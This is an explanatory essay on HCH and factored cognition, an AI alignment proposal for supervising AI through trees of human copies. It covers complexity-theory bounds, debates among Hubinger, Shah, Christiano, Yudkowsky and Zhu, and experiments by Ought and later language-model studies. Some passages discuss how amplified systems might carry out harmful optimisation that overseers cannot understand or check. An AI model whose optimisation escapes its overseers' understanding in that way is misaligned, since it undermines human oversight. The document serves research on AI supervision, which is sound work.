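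The translation repeatedly cuts the chain in half. To decide whether the machine can get from arrangement A to arrangement B within 2ᵏ steps, a copy looks for a middle arrangement C such that the machine can get from A to C, and from C to B, within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. The copies try every possible C, using one level of the tree for each symbol on the tape. A tape with a hundred cells requires about a hundred halvings, each taking a hundred levels, so the tree needs around 10,000 levels instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

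| Instructions to H | Questions per copy | Levels | Copies without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the whole tape | 1 | Up to exponentially many | Up to exponentially many |
| Deal with one quantifier | 2 | n + 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 |
| Ask about single cells | 3 | Up to exponentially many | Up to about 3 to the power of the number of levels |
| Pass on pointers to the tape | 1 | Always finite, with no general limit | The same as the number of levels |

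### Why weak HCH can't do more

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so he left open whether each scheme could do more than he had shown. For weak HCH, matching upper bounds follow from a short argument, provided every chain of questions ends and H always answers the same question the same way.

The argument also requires H's time to be polynomial in the length of the original question. If each copy's time instead grew with the length of the message it received, a copy given a longer tape would have longer to read it. The tape could then grow without limit from one copy to the next, and weak HCH would reach all of R without pointers. Hubinger measures time against the original question in his PSPACE proof. This is also closer to what anyone would want from H, since a person given a day to work doesn't get more time when the message is longer.

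Suppose first that the number of levels is polynomial. A single computer can evaluate the tree one branch at a time. It runs the top copy until that copy asks a question, pauses it, and works on the question in the same way. It has to remember only the paused copies on the current branch, one per level, and can reuse the memory when it moves to the next branch. Each level needs a polynomial amount of memory, so the total is also polynomial, and the tree can solve only problems in PSPACE. It can solve all of them by using the quantifier strategy.

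If the tree has no limit on levels but no message is longer than m bits, the whole tree can contain fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ different questions. A computer can work out each answer once, store it in a table, and look it up whenever a copy asks that question again. It can't get caught in a circle because every chain of questions ends. The total time is at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ times the time for one copy, which is exponential because m is polynomial in n. Weak HCH therefore reaches exactly EXP, and the commenter's proof can't be improved under these conditions.

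The table doesn't work for strong HCH, because a pointer can lead to an object of any size and the number of possible questions is unlimited. But if every chain ends, the tree for any one question is finite, so a computer with enough time and memory can evaluate it. Under these conditions, strong HCH can solve exactly the problems in R.

### Models that nobody could build

An optimal M for a problem in EXP would have to answer questions that no real computer could answer once they were long enough. One commenter under Hubinger's post thought this undermined the case for HCH and similar schemes. The commenter argued that nobody can build an optimal model, because it would solve problems outside P, which no machine can do in practice. But the existing safety arguments for these schemes are about optimal models, so they don't establish that any model people actually train would be safe.

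The commenter acknowledged that this assumes PSPACE is larger than P. The EXP result doesn't need that assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P. Another reader pointed out that ordinary computers run programs for problems outside P all the time, and these programs become impractical only as the questions get longer. The commenter replied that "can" meant "can in practice".

Shah thought the argument took the theorems too literally. He took P to stand for whatever H can do, and the proofs to illustrate how a scheme could turn a limited ability into a greater one. On this reading, the argument's first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible. Taking P literally leads to the same strange conclusion, because if people can solve every problem in P and machines can solve only those problems, then no machine can solve a problem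 that people can't.

Shah would give up the claim about people, because he can solve small cases of a logic puzzle thought to lie outside P but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P. The commenter had taken the claim from Hubinger's assumptions and didn't necessarily believe it either, but was inclined to accept that AI can offer only a polynomial speedup over humans.

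Hubinger agreed that his proofs are something like analogies, useful for judging how powerful each scheme is in theory. He also agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically carry over to real ones. But he didn't think this was necessarily bad news, since it only meant researchers would need guarantees that hold for non-optimal models.

His own proofs provide a small guarantee of that sort. M will answer correctly about the string 101 if it agrees with H consulting M on the five questions in that chain, even if it isn't optimal on every other question, and someone could check all five. Nobody could check a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ questions, and a single disagreement might change the final answer. So the guarantee is usable only when the tree is small enough that someone could have run it instead. The commenter seems to be right on this point, and an argument that a trained model is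 safe will need something besides these theorems.

The theorems may still be useful as a test of an idea. Shah compared them with convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Such proofs assume ideal conditions that never hold in practice, but he has more faith in an algorithm that began with such a proof and was then modified in the light of experience. He found the HCH proofs less convincing than the proof for debate, because he doesn't expect any of these schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. The debate proof is about narrowing a disagreement, which is how people hope real debates will work. The quantifier tree is a better analogy for HCH than the tape, because a person might well divide a question like "Does this plan survive every objection?" into cases.

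### Where the assumptions fail

A program in P can take more time over a longer question, and the definition of P concerns what happens as the question's length, n, grows without limit. Each copy of H has the same fixed day however long the question is, so there is a longest message he can read. In weak HCH, this means he could receive only finitely many different questions. Any finite set of questions is trivial in complexity theory, because a program could in principle store all the answers.

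For the same reason, the classes don't reflect improvements that people would care about. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, 1,111,111,111 copies each work for a day, but in Hubinger's terms the tree is no better than one person because its number of levels is fixed. Another commenter gave the example of estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design. An AI system that wrote the first good program for this would have done something valuable, even though the problem may have been in P all along.

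That commenter also pointed out that a problem can be in P even if nobody knows how to solve it. A program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be very fast if it already contains the proof. Hubinger's definition requires only that a strategy for H exists, but the people running the tree would have to find it. For a question such as which transit system a city should build, nobody has a Turing machine that computes the answer.

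This gap is narrower when H can recognise a good answer. Copies of H could look for a formal proof of a theorem by asking, symbol by symbol, whether any valid proof below a certain length begins in a given way. The copies at the bottom would check complete proofs. The tree would find a proof that no one knew in advance, but only by trying exponentially many candidates. The same kind of search could find a computer program or an engineering design if H had a reliable test for it. But HCH was meant for questions where H can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and a larger search only gives him more answers that he can't judge.

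Those questions also depend on H's values, which nobody can write out as a program. Irving therefore thinks a result of this kind is interesting only if it relativises. A proof relativises if it still works when everyone involved can also consult a source of answers whose inner workings nobody knows, and human judgment is such a source. Some famous results about checking long computations do not relativise, because they depend on rewriting the computation as algebra.

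The tape-passing proof still works if the machine can stop and ask which of two plans H prefers. The copy who handles that step has the whole tape, so he can read the plans and answer. A copy who asks about single cells would have to collect the plans' descriptions letter by letter, which is possible if they are short enough to read. A tree can therefore combine calculation with human judgment, though these arguments don't show that the judgment is good.

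Trained models depart from the assumptions in other ways. A neural network with a fixed limit on computation per answer can't be the optimal M for a problem outside P, however long it trains, and must get some of the longer questions wrong. It also trains on only a sample of questions, while the theorems require M to match H on every question.

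## Whether many short efforts can replace long thought

Hubinger's proofs help only where someone already has a program to run. For other questions, copies of H would have to divide the thinking itself among themselves. The hypothesis that they could is called factored cognition.

### Three claims in one

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who don't know the big picture. In its example, you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. You could look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but you couldn't learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a question about supersymmetry. Ought then supposes that you and every copy you consult can each delegate up to 100 tasks to further copies, who also get 15 minutes each, and asks which tasks, if any, you still couldn't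 do.

To make this precise, we have to fix how long each copy has, how long a message can be, and how good an answer must be. The hypothesis then makes three claims about a question:

- **A decomposition exists.** There is some tree of smaller questions that copies of H could each answer in the time allowed, and the replies add up to a good enough answer.
- **H can find it.** Copies who start with only general instructions would think of those smaller questions themselves.
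- **It is short enough to use.** The tree has few enough copies and levels for someone to run it or imitate it.

A problem can have a decomposition that is very hard to find, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Copies of H could divide the known proof into small steps and check each one, so a decomposition exists. This doesn't help copies who have never seen the proof. They would eventually find one by exhaustive search, but even if it were only 1,000 symbols long, with 50 symbols to choose from, there would be about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to try.

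The claim that some decomposition exists is close to trivial, because the copies in Hubinger's proofs can run any program that eventually stops. That program might even be an AI that none of the copies understand, which would defeat the purpose of using people. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists as an open problem whether anyone can safely divide every task we care about without running a program like that.

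### Handing over the work

In the FAQ, Zhu's case for factored cognition starts with a chain of copies, each continuing the previous one's work. A long enough chain would do the work of one person who thinks for years. If the tree can imitate one such person, it can imitate several who talk to one another, and so a team, a team of teams, and a company. Zhu concludes that even weak HCH could do the intellectual work of an economy as large as that of the United States.

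He also argues that tasks are often easier to divide than they seem. H can split a hard mathematics problem into thinking of possible approaches and trying each one. To think of approaches, H can pick out features of the problem and ask, for each feature, whether he has solved anything similar.

Some decisions clearly divide well. Suppose H wants to buy a house and would consider 100 cities, each with 20 neighbourhoods. He cares about ten things, such as safety, price and how easy it is to walk around. He could use 20,000 copies of himself to check one feature of one neighbourhood each. Another 2,000 copies would each read the ten reports on a neighbourhood and write an overall judgment, and 1,999 more would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. If each copy works for a day, one person would need about 66 years to do the same work.

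The chain is less plausible, because Ought requires each copy to have time to read the notes it inherits. Suppose H works an eight-hour day, and the notes from a full day's work take an hour to read. Once the notes record eight days' work, they take eight hours to read, and the next copy has no time to add anything. Unless someone shortens the notes, adding more copies can never take the chain past eight days' work.

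H can write summaries, or use pointers so that his successor opens only what he needs. Either way, someone has to know what will matter later. It's easy to summarise which neighbourhoods are safe, but someone who has studied a subject for a year knows many things he would never think to write down, such as which approaches are usually hopeless.

HCH might not need to match a long-lived person so closely. To supervise AI, it may be enough for a large team of copies of a non-expert to do as well as an expert, by whatever method. This claim is more modest, but comparing HCH to one person thinking for years then gives less reason to believe it.

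### Two billion years of reflection

Even a perfect chain would do no better than one person with unlimited time, so it matters what such a person could achieve. Zhu argues that every difficult insight comes from a series of smaller and easier ones, so a "universal reasoner", someone who can carry out any computation by reflecting, should eventually reach any such insight. He reports that Christiano thinks most people above some threshold of intelligence are universal reasoners and chimpanzees are not.

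Zhu's example is whether someone with an IQ of 120, who knows only arithmetic, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He reaches the answer in four steps:

| IQ | Premise | Years needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Could find a proof alone in 2,000 years | 2,000 |
| 160 | Takes 100 years to match one year at IQ 180 | 200,000 |
| 140 | Takes 100 years to match one year at IQ 160 | 20,000,000 |
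| 120 | Takes 100 years to match one year at IQ 140 | 2,000,000,000 |

Zhu supports the first premise by saying that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But they made it together, so 2,000 years of history included far more than 2,000 years of work. Each generation also brought new people who learned the subject afresh and found mistakes in what they had been taught, whereas a lone thinker might spend 500 years on a bad idea. HCH could supply as much labour as a community of mathematicians, but with much less variety, because every member would be H.

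The other three premises all use an exchange rate of 100, which nobody has measured. IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how many times faster one person thinks than another. If the rate were 1,000 at each step, the proof would take two trillion years, but the conclusion would still hold. It fails only if, at some step, no rate exists because one person can see a connection that the other would never see, however long he looked.

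The rate also has to hold at every stage of the project. At first, the person with an IQ of 160 only has to match someone who is starting to work out algebra. By the end, he has to match the last year of someone who has been thinking about mathematics for 1,999 years, so he must understand everything that person has built up. It may be plausible that 100 years of work can make up for 20 points of IQ in an ordinary year, but it seems much less plausible for that last year.

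The multiplication could also continue downwards, to an IQ of 100, then 80, and eventually to a chimpanzee. Christiano doesn't believe that a chimpanzee could prove the theorem in any length of time, so he must accept that the premise fails somewhere. The argument doesn't show that it fails below 120 rather than above it. So the example illustrates what it would mean for ordinary people to be universal reasoners, but gives little evidence that they are.

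At one day per copy, two billion years of thought would take about 730 billion copies. A tree in which each copy asks ten questions has that many by its thirteenth level. But Zhu's thinker works through those days in order and remembers the earlier ones, so the number of copies alone isn't enough.

### From no calculus to general relativity

The ten-level tree is a smaller test of the same idea. Christiano, commenting as paulfchristiano, guessed that it could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, but added that the answer depends on the human and is hard to know. The tree does about three million years of work in total. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, but he had already learned calculus and could use mathematics that others had worked out. The tree has plenty of labour, so the difficulty is the one cousin_it raised, that nobody becomes fluent in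 calculus in a day.

Suppose a copy who knows only algebra receives the question "How fast is t² growing when t = 3?" and a note explaining what to do. He finds that t² grows at an average rate of 6.1 between 3 and 3.1, and 6.01 between 3 and 3.01, so he replies that the answer seems to be 6. Another copy collects replies for different values of t and guesses that the rate is always 2t. A third proves this by algebra and stores the rule. Later copies can use the rule without knowing why it works. A tree could plausibly build a table of calculus results this way, even though no copy was fluent in calculus.

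The physics is harder, because somebody has to think of explaining gravity as the curvature of space and time, as Einstein's theory does. A copy who first learned about curvature that morning would have a few hours to notice that it might be relevant to falling objects. The copies in the tree could try pairing every idea from geometry with every fact from physics, but someone would still have to recognise the promising pairs before thousands of copies spent their day on the rest.

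People have reached general relativity by steps that others can learn. Christiano's guess requires the much stronger assumption that people with one day each would choose those steps, and that a billion such people would be enough. He gave no argument for the number, so it is best treated as his intuition.

### Workers who don't understand the work

Yudkowsky had put a similar challenge to Christiano. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, he asks how copies with a day each could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. A network learns by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and it can learn in fewer steps by using information about how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of this information,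 called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation uses the information without writing out the table.

The copies in Yudkowsky's example are bright but know only arithmetic, and they can get as far as algebra by the end of the day. He chose Hessian-free optimisation as the example because he knew of no everyday metaphor for it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but no such picture would let someone without a real grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

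Yudkowsky accepts that the copies could succeed by running a program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. But then, he argues, their good intentions would make no difference, because they couldn't make sure that the program served good ends without knowing what it was doing. He compares this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the man inside still can't use it to order the food he likes.

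Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and had the impression that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not unfair.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the idea that anything made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought particular optimisation pressures within a system make it misaligned. He therefore hoped to start with weak agents that weren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable systems without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, which would leave him with the original problem.

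Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be divided, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He didn't propose testing Hessian-free optimisation itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. The proposal was a sensible way to move the argument forward, but it didn't answer Yudkowsky's question of how a team would come to understand something that none of its members could learn in a day. Christiano's reply explains only how the team might avoid doing harm.

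Yudkowsky also doubted that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, was a good model for amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, learns to predict the results of the search, and then searches again using what it learned. The rules of Go determine who has won, so there is always an outside standard. Suppose instead that a network's moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training another network to predict the result of a long run would save time, but without an outside standard, the moves would still not improve past that point.

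Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers, as universal reasoners would. Yudkowsky was happier with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but he understood that the training method couldn't collect enough examples if each person worked for a month. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

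### Skills that nobody can explain

Some abilities don't seem to consist of steps at all. Zhu's FAQ discusses three: playing Go, recognising images and translating.

Zhu says that copies can play Go by searching. Each copy takes one position and asks other copies about the positions that could follow. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead takes nearly 16 million copies at the bottom of the tree, and ten moves ahead takes about 10²⁴. Zhu adds that amplification and distillation would learn Go much as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, does. The comparison is fair, but AlphaZero avoids the enormous search because its network has learned to estimate who is winning. Nobody has divided that estimate into steps, so the example is better evidence for distillation than for factored cognition.

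Zhu finds images harder, but thinks copies could manage if people have clear names for the visual features. One copy could look for a cat's ears and another for its whiskers. Translation is harder still, because fluent speakers often know that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing why. This hardly matters if H speaks both languages, since one copy can translate a sentence in a few minutes without explaining how. The difficulty comes when the tree has to match a skill H lacks, such as that of a model trained on millions of translated sentences.

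Zhu recalls Christiano saying, roughly, that at some point you have to rely on a brute statistical pattern, such as X commonly leading to Y, that you can't break down further. With pointers, copies could at least collect such patterns. To find out how translators usually handle a phrase, 10,000 copies could each read 100 of a million stored sentence pairs and count how often each translation appears. But nobody would know why the usual translation was right, and the next phrase would need another count.

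The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for sudden insights that he couldn't explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story about a puzzle set on a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Copies of H could solve this easily. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so if 451 copies test one value of n each, the copy testing 288 will find that x is 204.

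Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, an expression with fractions nested inside fractions, that solved the whole class of problems. Copies might find it too, but one of them would have to think of calculating (2n + 1)/(2x) for the values that work. The four smallest such values of n are 1, 8, 49 and 288, with x equal to 1, 6, 35 and 204. The results are 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, which anyone who knows about continued fractions might recognise as approximations to the square root of 2.

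One reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* replied that Ramanujan probably didn't think very differently from other brilliant mathematicians. A system that could imitate winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, should therefore be able to imitate him. This makes Ramanujan less of a special case, but we still don't know whether copies of an ordinary person could imitate a Fields medallist.

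Christiano thinks this question matters beyond mathematics. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. He wants a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation, a property he calls ascription universality. If an AI had flashes of insight like Ramanujan's, the copies supervising it would have to work out what produced them, which could take far more work than the AI had done.

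### Copies as colleagues

Most people's experience of divided thinking comes from organisations, and it isn't always encouraging. Some critics see HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. They point out that most people in real bureaucracies already mean well, so replacing them with well-meaning copies might not solve much.

When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, the owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. Similarly, a product designer who can code tends to do better than a designer and an engineer working together. Businesses would pay a great deal for a general way to make collaborators as effective as one person with their combined expertise, but they still don't have one.

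The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to discover that the customer never needed what everyone thought they did. To see this, someone has to know about all three. Ten engineers can manage if they constantly explain things to one another, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would have too much to explain.

Defenders of HCH reply that copies differ from employees. Employees have interests of their own, which economists blame for many of the inefficiencies in organisations. Employees are also expensive, so companies have to economise on managers and meetings. HCH could assign 99 copies to explaining, checking and coordinating for every one who worked on the problem itself. Every copy would also follow the same working rules, so HCH's designers could put great effort into them, whereas a company has to train each new employee.

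Aligned copies with unlimited free labour would still have the problems of human organisations, partly because people who share a goal may lack one another's information. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating which risks each of them could take. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each unit of infection risk, a price based on what the housemates thought their own lives were worth. This saved most of the negotiation. The housemates had trusted one another to be honest from the start, but had found it hard to work out how much one person's outing would harm the others. Copies of H designing different parts of a car would have the same difficulty, however willing they were to help one another.

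Unlimited labour could help with this, because H can ask other copies to find out what the rest of the design needs. But whoever reads their reports still has only a day. If the solution depends on an unexpected link between the laser and the customer, at least one copy has to see both facts together. With 10,000 facts there are about 50 million pairs, and an unlimited tree could give each pair to a different copy. For links between three facts it would need about 167 billion copies, and each would have to judge whether its combination mattered without knowing much about the rest of the project. Unlimited labour therefore answers the critics fairly well for the ideal HCH, but much less well for any tree that somebody might run.

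Defenders also argue that the size of the tree would allow methods that no company could use, since a hundred rounds of amplification with two questions per copy would approximate a team of about 2¹⁰⁰. Critics answer that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that a change at some enormous size could just as well be for the worse. Still, people divide work very well in production lines and competitive markets, and companies regularly do things that none of their employees could do alone. HCH needs a more general way of dividing work than these, because if even one essential part of a problem takes longer than a day and can't be divided, the copies above it won't get the answer they need.

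## What experiments with divided work have found

HCH needs people to divide up their thinking without being given the steps. Since 2018, researchers have tested parts of this, first with groups of people and later with language models. Most experiments made the job easier, for example by dividing the problem for the workers or by letting every worker see all of it. How well the division worked depended mainly on the type of task.

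### Programmers in relay

In one of Ought's early experiments, people worked in a chain, each continuing from the previous person's notes. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers volunteered between September and November 2018 to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and a computer program. The first player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then passed everything to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

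The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The score looks worse than it is, because most puzzles got little attention. An earlier count by Ought (2018) gives 281 turns in total, or about 70 minutes of work per puzzle, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had at most four turns. One person might well have failed to solve many of them in that time too. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even without the relay, and Ought had no comparison group of people working alone.

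Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient than ordinary work when the players are inexperienced. In the comments under the post, Goldhaber added that the experiment hadn't been very informative about factored cognition, because he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software was to blame.

The individual chains are more useful than the score. In the longest, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle, so they didn't fail for lack of labour. One line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the program was too complicated for any player to find the mistake in ten minutes. Another puzzle counts as unsolved although the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

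One participant described spending a whole turn reading documents that had grown to ten pages. Zhu's chain of copies has the same problem, since the notes eventually take more time to read than a worker has. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that made sense by itself. For one puzzle about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

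Some players learned to spend their turns tidying the notes and listing what to do next. Ought noticed that people needed several attempts to get used to this, since their instinct was to solve as much as they could themselves. Copies of H could start with instructions to work this way. The relay also differed from HCH in that the players had different skills, everyone could read the original puzzle, and nobody could ask a subquestion and wait for the reply.

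### Trees of readers

Ought's other program, Mosaic, let people work together on a tree of questions and subquestions. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from AI organisations such as OpenAI. In six of them, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or ask subquestions and give them part of the remaining time budget. The program assigned the work automatically because human managers had found this too difficult.

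A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, about twelve times as long. The groups therefore finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the sessions were meant to improve its methods and probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

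Ought found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, so it came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters each way. It also added "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. This saves a lot of labour but makes the experiment less like HCH, because some of the answers come from people who have all the background information.

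A later experiment tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can tell if its conclusion is true. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read an entire review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim out of short quotes. A second expert added quotes that might undermine the argument. At least four judges, who each saw only a single step, estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

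Ought compared three versions. In the simplest, judges saw only the claim, and in the next, they also saw the quotes. In the largest, some judges checked whether quotes supported subclaims, and others checked whether the subclaims supported the main claim.

| What the judges checked | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
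| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, looking for settings that rarely accepted a false claim. Under two other settings, the accuracy of the largest version fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they thought most claims were true, including the false ones.

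The difference between the two versions with quotes is even less certain, because it amounts to about one claim and some judges in the largest version had 600 characters to read instead of 400. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that people can catch a bad argument by checking its parts separately, but it doesn't show that adding a level helps.

One mistake is a small, real example of the worry that one person may need to know two facts at once. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which makes them sound like teenagers. The review makes clear that they are older, and that one is a college graduate, but these details are scattered across the text. Ought found it hard to fit them into a 200-character rebuttal, so the judges never saw evidence that would have been clear to anyone who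 read the whole review.

The experts had also read the review and knew the answer before they built the argument. The judges only had to check a decomposition, which is easier than finding one. In HCH, the same people would have to find decompositions and check them, and nobody at the top would have read the review.

### Following a known procedure

Language models made it easier to run many more steps than Ought's volunteers could. In an early test, EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, solve nested arithmetic problems either directly or in several steps. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right in steps and 15% directly. With three levels, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. Dividing the problems helped a great deal, but every step had to be right, and longer problems had more steps.

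Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way around this for one task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best language models solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

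Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the disks' positions, the previous move and a complete strategy for the puzzle. It returned the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call. The system collected at least three answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that had the wrong format or were longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), because such answers usually meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

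The system made every move correctly, using more than three million answers from the model. In preliminary tests, small models made mistakes about as rarely as expensive reasoning models, and the team estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models.

This is very close to the chain in Hubinger's proof, in which each copy of H carries out one step of a program and passes on the whole tape. The list of 20 disk positions is short enough to serve as the tape. Hubinger assumed that H never makes a mistake on an easy step. Here, voting is used to correct mistakes, which works only if different calls rarely make the same one. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both runs, but one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting.

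Like Hubinger's copies, the calls followed a procedure that somebody else had supplied. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution (carrying out a plan), not insight (coming up with one). They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. Their experiment is good evidence that a very long chain of unreliable workers can be reliable when the steps are small and known.

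Ought had already shown that a person who knows a procedure can teach it to a machine in this way with very little labour. Its prototype Affable saved each human answer as a rule and reused the rule whenever the same situation came up, much like the caching described earlier. Derek Elkins used it to teach the procedure for evaluating expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any program. After he had worked through two small examples, Affable could evaluate every other expression without further help, including ones that loop forever.

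### Documents too long to read

A long document is easier to divide than most problems because it already comes in parts. In 2021, Wu and colleagues summarized books by summarizing sections and then summarizing those summaries. Later systems apply the same idea to other questions and can go back to the original text when a summary has left something out.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the document outside the model, in a Python programming environment. The top model receives the document's length and a short extract, and writes code to search the text, split it, or send pieces to other models as subquestions. This is much like giving H a pointer to a book. One difference is that the code can send a subquestion about every line of the document in a loop, so the branching factor doesn't depend on how fast the top model can write.

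The team tested several depths of recursion. At depth 0, the model can run code but cannot consult other models. At depth 1, it can consult models that answer directly, which makes a tree with two levels. At depths 2 and 3, the consulted models can also run code and consult others. The top model was GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, and the models below it were the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

Three of the tests show how the benefit depends on the task. In the first, the model had to answer a question using facts scattered through 1,000 documents, far too much text for GPT-5 to read at once. In the second, it had to label every entry in a long list by meaning and combine the labels. In the third, it had to answer questions about pairs of entries in a similar list, so the number of things to check grew with the square of the list's length. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per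 question.

| System | 1,000 documents | Labelling a list | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
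| Recursive, depth 3 | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For the 1,000 documents, most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code. Letting the model consult others added only three or four points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant that also used GPT-5, scored 94 when the documents were in a file. So a tree adds little when the task is to find a few facts in a large set of documents.

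Labelling a list is different because it requires understanding each entry. Without other models to consult, the recursive system did worse than GPT-5 alone. Its score rose by 20 points once it could consult them, but further levels made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that another model handled this kind of task by sending the lines to other models for labelling. When it couldn't, it had to rely on crude keyword rules.

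Comparing pairs is the only one of the three tasks where every extra level raised the score substantially. It also produced the best result in any of these experiments for a tree with more than two levels, and the deepest tree cost less on average than the system with nobody to consult. However, the test had only 20 questions, and costs varied a lot between runs. Across the tests, a typical recursive run was cheaper than asking the base model directly, but a few runs in which the system struggled cost so much that recursive runs were more expensive on average.

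The results were less encouraging with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. Extra levels improved its score on the 1,000 documents from 45 at depth 1 to 69 at depth 3. But its score fell from 48 to 32 on labelling a list, and from 56 to 44 on questions about large collections of code. The model often wrote code that didn't run, and at greater depths the models it consulted made the same kind of mistake. A deeper tree helped only when its nodes were good enough at managing other nodes.

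These systems still leave out much of what makes HCH difficult. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini aren't copies of each other, and a tree of four levels is small. More importantly, it's fairly obvious how to divide a list into lines or pairs of lines. A patient person could do the same work and check the result, so the experiments don't test HCH on the questions it was meant for, which are too large for a person to work through.

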